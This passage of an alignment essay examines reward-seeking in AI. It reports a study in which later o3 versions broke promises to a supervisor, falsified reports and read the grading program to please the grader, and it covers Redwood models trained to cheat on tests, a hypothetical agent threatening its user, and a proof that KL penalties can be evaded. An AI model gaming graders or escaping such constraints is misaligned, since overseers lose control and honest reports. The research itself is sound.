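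In practice, developers first train a model on text and then reward it at the end of separate episodes, through a channel that is relatively hard to tamper with. The commenter thinks this approach will last because it makes the reward signal fairly effective. Episodes are easier to judge than an endless stream of behaviour, and the shared background of human text may help developers predict what a model will learn from a reward.

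The commenter prefers to model the problem as an assistance game, in which an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences without being told what they are. Cohen and colleagues argue that the same ambiguity arises in assistance games, because everything the agent learns about the person passes through its hardware. The commenter answers that people know their observations pass through their eyes and ears, and still learn what others want.

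Wyeth's own position is more modest than the convergence claim. He provisionally treats AIXI as the simplest model that contains the problems of aligning a superintelligence, which could be true even if no real system ever resembles it. AIXI Labs also says it won't recommend training language models to be more like AIXI, and might recommend against it.

The commenter seems right that greater capability doesn't imply convergence to AIXI. An agent can get better at earning reward by getting better at what its developers intend, and its behaviour during training may look the same as if it were converging to AIXI. But reward can also fail as a signal of what developers intend. A model may learn to pursue what graders like instead, even if nobody has tampered with the reward channel.

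### Measuring reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in a real training run. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Observing a model isn't enough to measure this, because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the users want.

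The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and the users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

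The documents had to set two parties against each other because, in early trials, they described only one party's preference and models assumed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. To check the improved method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

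They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On 14 coding evaluations, they compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. On average, later versions sided more with the grader in all three comparisons. Comparisons that left the grader out changed much less, so the versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

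In a second experiment, about honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late version. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

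Højmark and colleagues also examined models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, so the tendency evidently depends a good deal on the model.

The effect may also depend on the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or a different kind, but we can't tell which from one failed replication on another model.

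These results are good evidence against a strong reading of Turner's objection, that training with reward wouldn't make a model care about what gets rewarded. They aren't evidence that o3 would take control of its reward channel. The late version did what it believed the grader would like, within a task the researchers had set. Some versions searched for the grading program and read it, in up to a third of samples on certain tests, but that is a much smaller step than replacing it.

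A commenter on *Physics of RL* illustrates the difference with an agent that gets reward according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent could take control of the reward number, or it could leave the number alone and force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. Both are disastrous, but Cohen and colleagues predict only the first. The measure of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish between them, nor between a model that values reward for its own sake and one that pleases its grader to protect some other goal.

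### Staying close to an imitator

Developers already have a partial defence, which is to penalize a model for moving away from a trusted starting point. They begin with a base model $\pi_0$ that imitates human text, and maximize reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $\pi_0$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that the best policy under this objective has the form

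$$\pi^*(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta},$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The base model acts like a prior and the reward like evidence.

Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that tricks the grader into giving a reward of 1, while all other outputs earn 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trick's probability rises only to about 0.015 percent. With $\beta = 0.02$, it rises above 99.99 percent. The penalty limits how much the policy can raise small probabilities, so the result depends heavily on the probabilities the base model assigns.

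In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Michael Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell prove that this defence can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator with a universal prior. The penalty would ideally keep the agent close to a trusted person, but it keeps the agent close to a model that is uncertain what the person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, this uncertainty lets the agent act very differently from the person with little penalty.

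Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, and $U$ a utility function that the agent would like to maximize. Among the imitator's hypotheses is one on which the person behaves exactly as the imitator expects until $E$ occurs and pursues $U$ from then on. No earlier data count against it, because it has made the same predictions as the imitator all along. Its weight is therefore still about $2^{-c}$, where $c$ is roughly $K(E) + K(U)$ plus a constant. By dominance, an agent that follows this hypothesis after $E$ has a limited total divergence from the imitator:

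$$D(\pi_U \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; c \text{ bits}.$$

(The exact theorem covers any performance short of the optimum and charges a few more bits to specify how good it should be.)

If $c$ is 100, the agent is penalized for at most 100 bits, whether it pursues $U$ for ten steps or for a million. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 units of reward per bit and pursuing $U$ brings an extra 0.4 per step. The whole penalty is at most 10 units, so the extra reward makes up for it within 25 steps. The penalty could be far larger if the divergence were measured against the real person. For example, if the person would take each of these actions with a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence would grow by about 10 bits at every step.

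Dominance, the property that made universal prediction reliable, makes the constraint unreliable here. Unlike the argument about testing the reward signal, this theorem relies on the universal prior. Simple descriptions of $E$ and $U$ keep the penalty small. Unprecedented events happen all the time, and the agent may be able to cause one itself.

Language models only approximate Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model that played a teacher in a conversation with a student. They rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's words and limited its total divergence from the base model. The trained teacher often gave empty replies. A good teacher would be unlikely to do this, but after a few empty replies the base model itself gives more of them a high probability, so continuing adds little divergence.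 The researchers consider current systems too weak to show the failure exactly as the theorem describes it, but they treat the experiment as a sign that the failure may matter in practice.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.001, the imitator uses 0.001. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

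If the true description of the person is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Staying close to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as staying close to the person. Cohen and colleagues show that this holds if the imitator's threshold for discarding hypotheses is low enough. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" with "Don't do anything I might never do". The pessimistic imitator can't be computed in practice, and a low threshold makes it ask for help more often.
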